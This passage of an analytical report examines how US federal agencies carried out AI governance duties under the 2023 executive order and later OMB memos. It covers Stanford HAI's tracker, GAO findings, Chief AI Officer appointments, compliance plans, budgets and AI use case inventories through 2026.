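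One of the 13 contradicts the White House's April 2024 claim that agencies had finished every 90-day action on time. The General Services Administration had until late January to issue a framework for deciding which new technologies, starting with generative AI, should go first through the government's security approval process for cloud services. It issued the final framework on 27 June, five months late, so the claim is wrong in this case unless a draft counts as issuing the framework. GAO still counted the work as fully implemented because it was judging completion, not timeliness.

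GAO's findings are good evidence that agencies have often finished work for which there is no public proof, but they do not show that agencies had finished the 20 requirements that Stanford HAI could not confirm. The 13 requirements in GAO's findings all come from the order's sections on government management and implementation, so they exclude the visa duties, the reporting rule and the infrastructure assessments.

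### Where the record stops

Stanford HAI last updated the statuses on 18 June 2024. Of the 108 requirements with deadlines, 69 had fallen due by day 180, which leaves about 39 with no published Stanford analysis. The White House issued further fact sheets on 26 July and 30 October. The researchers linked to them at the top of the spreadsheet but did not update the statuses.

A few of the 39 have a status because agencies started early. The Labor Department published guidance on AI and discrimination in hiring by federal contractors six months before its deadline. Most have nothing. In the four sections tabulated above, 23 requirements fell due after day 180, and the status columns are blank for 18 of them. Those 18 include some of the order's most substantial tasks:

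- a report to the president on powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download
- a proposed presidential memorandum on AI in national security
- a Justice Department report on AI in criminal justice

At least one of the 39 was due after the order's revocation, as the National Science Foundation had until April 2025 to establish four new AI research institutes.

The published counts do not support a claim, repeated online, that Stanford found agencies had completed about 85 percent of the order. Stanford HAI gives no such figure on the tracker's summary page. Eighty-five percent of the order's 150 requirements is about 128, which is more than the number that had deadlines. The 49 requirements confirmed at day 180 are 33 percent of the order.

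The figure may combine finished and unfinished work, as the 90 percent rate at day 90 did. In the four sections tabulated above, 35 of the 42 requirements then due (83 percent) were either implemented or in progress, so the rate for all 69 requirements due in the first six months could be near 85 percent. That would mean outsiders could see at least some progress on about 85 percent of those requirements, which is a much weaker claim than that 85 percent of the order was complete.

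## Agency leadership in 2024 and what followed the revocation

A line-by-line tracker works poorly for a duty that falls on every agency, because a single status has to cover hundreds of separate successes and failures. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracked a few such duties across 266 federal agencies. Its co-authors included Meinhardt and Ho, from the earlier Stanford studies, and a lawyer from the Administrative Conference.

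The white paper covers Chief AI Officers, compliance plans and budgets. M-24-10, the memo that OMB issued on 28 March 2024 to carry out part of the 2023 order, required the first two. Agencies had 60 days to name an officer and 180 days, until 24 September, to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use the kinds of AI the memo covered and did not expect to. The memo told agencies only to consider what resources they needed and to request more where necessary, so the budget figures measure priorities rather than compliance.

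### Officers and plans by group of agency

To find the officers, the researchers repeated much of the public search from the 2022 audit and also looked for names in the compliance plans themselves. These were the results on 20 October 2024:

| Agencies | Number | Officer publicly named | Plan or no-AI statement published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Financial Officers Act agencies | 24 | 24 (100%) | 24 (100%) |
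| Other agencies with at least 1,000 staff | 11 | 9 (82%) | 6 (55%) |
| Both groups of large agencies | 35 | 33 (94%) | 30 (86%) |
| All agencies and sub-agencies | 266 | 80 (30%) | 55 (21%) |

Five of the 24 and three of the six published their plans late, all within weeks of the deadline. Of the 55 documents, 42 were plans and 13 were statements that the agency had no AI to report.

The bottom row looks worse than it should, partly because OMB had not specified whether a sub-agency needed its own plan, and many departments wrote one plan for all their branches. Among parent bodies alone, 76 percent had named an officer and 64 percent had published a plan or statement. The memo also required agencies to report the officer's name to OMB, not to the public. The 30 percent therefore measures public disclosure, and Wang and colleagues think the rate of appointment was much higher.

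The researchers contrast the 86 percent with the 12 percent of agencies that had published Agency AI Plans under the AI Leadership Order by 2022. The two groups differ, because the 86 percent covers only large agencies, while 19 of the 41 agencies in the earlier count were independent regulators. But a closer comparison still shows a big improvement. None of those regulators had a plan in 2022, so the rate for the other agencies was 5 of 22 (23 percent), against 24 of 24 for the Chief Financial Officers Act agencies in 2024. The researchers do not claim to know the cause. Public attention to AI had grown greatly in between, and OMB had appointed a director for AI. The 2024 memo was also clearer about which agencies it covered.

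### How the researchers scored the plans

OMB had given agencies a template for their plans, which the researchers reconstructed from sentences that agencies had copied into their answers. One instruction, to describe any barriers to the responsible use of AI, appeared word for word in 11 plans. The researchers split the 18 items in their reconstruction into 58 questions and scored each plan "yes", "partial" or "no" on each question. For example, an item on the offices represented on an agency's AI governance body became one question about whether the body existed and another about whether the plan identified the offices.

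Agencies did not have to answer every item, so a low score is not a breach of the memo. The scores measure how much an agency was able or willing to explain, and most plans were thin on detail:

| Subject | Plans that reported some action | Plans that went further |
|---|---|---|
| Governance body | 37 of 42 (88%) referred to one | 14 (33%) explained how it would achieve its aims |
| Generative AI | 25 (60%) had internal guidance | 9 (21%) explained how safeguards worked |
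| AI use case inventory | 31 (74%) had a process for collecting uses | 21 (50%) explained how they would make the information complete |
| AI staff | 36 (86%) had or planned efforts to add expertise | 17 (40%) named the hiring powers they would use |

Agencies that gave details had made different choices. The Social Security Administration had blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services to protect personal data. The State Department allowed such tools but required a person to review everything they produced.

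Twenty-eight plans identified barriers to using AI responsibly. Agencies cited too little money, too few specialists, slow security approval for cloud services, and poor access to data. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded", and the Treasury objected that federal definitions of AI kept changing. This is better evidence on capacity than the 2022 audit had because it comes from the agencies themselves. However, agencies explaining slow progress have a reason to blame their budgets.

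The plans also only stated what agencies intended to do, so a "yes" in the Stanford scores did not guarantee a functioning governance board. All 24 plans from the Chief Financial Officers Act agencies referred to a governance body, including the Small Business Administration's. Nearly two years later, that agency's inspector general concluded that it needed an AI governance board, the government technology news site FedScoop reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency may have set up a body that lapsed or never worked.

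### Officers with other jobs

Of the 80 officers the researchers identified, 71 (89 percent) also held another senior post. At least 23 were also their agency's chief information officer, 12 its chief data officer and five its chief technology officer. Some held three titles. Only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government, a computer science professor who had worked in government earlier.

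OMB allowed these double appointments if the official had significant expertise in AI. The researchers could check this only roughly, from public biographies. Forty-five of the 80 had worked in technology outside government, but few of those had worked in AI. Three had doctorates in computer science. One officer told the researchers in an anonymous interview that there was too little knowledge of AI even on the council where the officers met.

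Interviewees gave reasons for and against adding the role to an existing official's job. Agencies had 60 days and no new money to fill it, and an insider already knew the systems and the people. A small agency might not have enough work for a full-time officer. Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated post, because questions from Congress, auditors and journalists took up time on top of the AI work.

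An AI officer who is also a chief information officer with control of the agency's technology budget may be better able to stop a bad project than a full-time AI officer with no staff. The study cannot settle whether a second job weakens an officer, because the researchers did not measure how much time officers spent on AI, whom they could overrule, or whether any project changed because of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they checked formal compliance and could not assess its effect. They warn of "compliance theater", in which agencies satisfy the rules without anybody leading. Ho had a stake in the question, as a member of the national advisory committee that first recommended the post.

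### Requests for money

The researchers looked for AI funding in the budget requests that agencies sent Congress for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024. They found documents for 240 of the 266 agencies, used a program to search them for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "Chief AI Officer", and checked each match by hand.

Ninety-four agencies (35 percent) discussed AI activities, but only 60 gave AI its own line in the budget. The other 206 of the 266 agencies (77 percent) had no separate line. Among the 240 agencies with documents, the share was 75 percent. According to the paper's summary, 65 percent made no specific request for AI funding. That understates the gap, because 65 percent is the share with no recorded discussion of AI activities, including agencies whose documents the team never found.

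The Defense Department asked for $435 million for its chief digital and AI office, which was set up in 2022, before the memo. Other agencies' requests for their officers' operations averaged $270,000. Twenty agencies asked for staff to support the officer, and those other than Defense each wanted one to nine full-time positions.

These sums suggest that most officers had little help, but they are weak evidence of how agencies responded to the memo. The budget process starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report from the think tank Brookings. Work on the 2025 requests would therefore have begun in spring 2023, months before President Biden signed the 2023 order. The 2026 requests would have been a better test. Agencies can also pay for AI work from general technology budgets, which the search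 would miss.

### The revocation and the duties that survived

The white paper was out of date almost at once, because President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled other directives. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to GAO, called for an AI action plan and for OMB to revise M-24-10 and a companion memo on buying AI.

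Stanford HAI posted a notice at the top of the spreadsheet for the 2023 order that it would no longer update the tracker. The Stanford page still offers the spreadsheet to view or download, alongside the other studies. As of April 2026, the newest study listed there was still the one from January 2025.

M-24-10 outlived the order behind it by ten weeks. On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced it with M-25-21, and OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) kept most of the machinery that the white paper had examined:

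- **Chief AI Officers.** Every agency had 60 days to keep or name one. Officials could still hold other posts. At smaller agencies the minimum rank fell by one grade, from 15 to 14 on the main federal pay scale.
- **Governance boards.** The Chief Financial Officers Act agencies had 90 days to convene one and could use an existing body.
- **Compliance plans.** Agencies had 180 days to publish a new plan or a no-AI statement, and must do so again every two years until 2036, the same end date as before.
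- **AI use case inventories.** Agencies must still update and publish them at least once a year.

Chief AI Officers must now also support their agency's efforts to track its AI spending. This could eventually give researchers better data than word searches in budget requests, which are the weakest part of the white paper.

The new memo gives agencies more discretion, which FAS, a science policy think tank, argues makes consistent implementation harder. But the memo also keeps much of the earlier policy, which is striking given that the president had just revoked the order behind it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also emphasizes how much the new administration kept.

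This is partly because several of these duties never depended on the 2023 order. OMB bases the compliance plans on the AI in Government Act. The inventories are based on the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and the Trustworthy AI Order. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites both, along with the new memo. The 2022 act's five-year inventory requirement should expire around the start of 2028 unless Congress extends it. After that, the inventories would again depend on orders and memos that a president can withdraw.

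Both AI orders from Trump's first term remained in use. M-25-21 directs agencies to align their internal policies with the Trustworthy AI Order and refers them to OMB's 2020 memo on regulating AI, written under the AI Leadership Order. In September 2025 GAO included both orders among its sources for a list of 94 current AI requirements that applied across government or affected all of it. GAO was also still pressing agencies to carry out its 35 recommendations from 2023, many of which concerned the Trustworthy AI Order. By July 2025 agencies had carried out four. One of these was for the personnel office to produce the list of staff rotation programmes required by that order.

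The revocation removed the basis for duties imposed only by the 2023 order, and the order's hiring drive seems to have faded. Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements mentioning AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report. The two counts may use different criteria. The government was also cutting staff overall, so the revocation was only one possible cause.

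### Inventories after the revocation

OMB's instructions for 2025 removed two of the uncertainties that had complicated the 2022 audit. An agency that uses no AI must post a notice saying so, which means a missing inventory can no longer be explained by the agency having nothing to report. Agencies must also publish in a machine-readable file at a standard web address. They may withhold a use where the law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment. They can report twenty common office uses, such as summarizing reports or sorting email, collectively instead of one by one.

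A government shutdown delayed the publication deadline from December to 28 January 2026. Some agencies missed the new deadline, including the Environmental Protection Agency, which first published its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* on 10 February.

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory of federal AI uses on 14 April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that it contains 3,611 uses, up 105 percent from 1,757 the year before. Brookings puts the growth at 69 percent, which is the better figure because the 1,757 was an early count for 2024. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the fuller count of 2,133. By Brookings' count, the 2025 total is about five times the 2023 total.

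Some of the growth is only better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to the agency's decision to include research projects rather than to much change in its use of AI, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA in either year, the growth is about 51 percent. The total also includes systems that agencies were still developing or testing, and retired systems make up about 9 percent of it. It leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and, as Brookings notes, any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

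Agencies now routinely publish inventories, and the doubts are now about their contents. Under M-25-21, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact in 2025, 12 percent of the total. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards themselves in place, so a blank entry in January shows that the agency had not reported what OMB asked for, but not that a safeguard was missing.

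Agencies also decide for themselves what counts as high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had flagged under the Biden-era rules, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. The usual reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that she considers this definition extremely narrow. Her concern is reasonable, since an agency can nearly always point to a human who made the final decision. To challenge a label, outsiders would need to see how officials use the system, which the inventory does not show.

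### Who tracks the newer policies

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It consists of recommendations to agencies, so an agency that ignores one has not necessarily broken a rule. Most of the recommendations also have no deadline to judge an agency against.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) keeps a tracker of the plan's provisions. It records who is responsible for each, who supports them and what type of action the plan calls for. This resembles the first stage of Stanford's method, which splits a text into separate duties, but CSET describes no field for whether anyone has done the work. Another CSET project, AGORA, collects the texts and summaries of more than 900 AI laws and policies, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 3* (2025). Readers can use it to find a duty, but not to check whether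 anyone has carried it out.

The nearest equivalent to Stanford's verification is Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from a policy research institute in Washington. It judges the plan's 103 recommendations by public evidence up to 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
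| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

Most of the recommendations have seen progress, as the Wilson Center emphasizes, but the same table shows that outsiders could confirm completion for only one in 15. "Completed" here means only that the government has produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new programme. The Commerce Department, for instance, had set up a programme to promote exports of American AI and received 78 applications, but had not publicly named any export packages as priorities. The audit found no sign of the plan's proposed mechanism for companies that make synthetic DNA to share information about suspicious customers.

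The Wilson Center is sympathetic to the plan and tends to excuse the gaps. It attributes slow progress on infrastructure to how hard it has become to build anything in America, which may be right, but the audit did not test this explanation. The audit's counts are more useful than its sympathetic commentary, but they should not be compared with Stanford's 71 percent for the 2023 order, which covered only binding duties already due.

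Stanford checked the 2023 order line by line, but GAO, the Wilson Center and CSET have not done the same for the executive orders signed since January 2025. GAO's list of 94 requirements draws on several of these later orders, including those on data centre permits, AI exports and the political neutrality of AI models that agencies buy. GAO did not judge whether agencies had met the requirements. Officials from OMB and the White House science office declined to meet GAO's reviewers, although the science office sent written comments. The Wilson Center describes later measures, such as a December 2025 order on challenging state AI laws, where they relate to the Action Plan.
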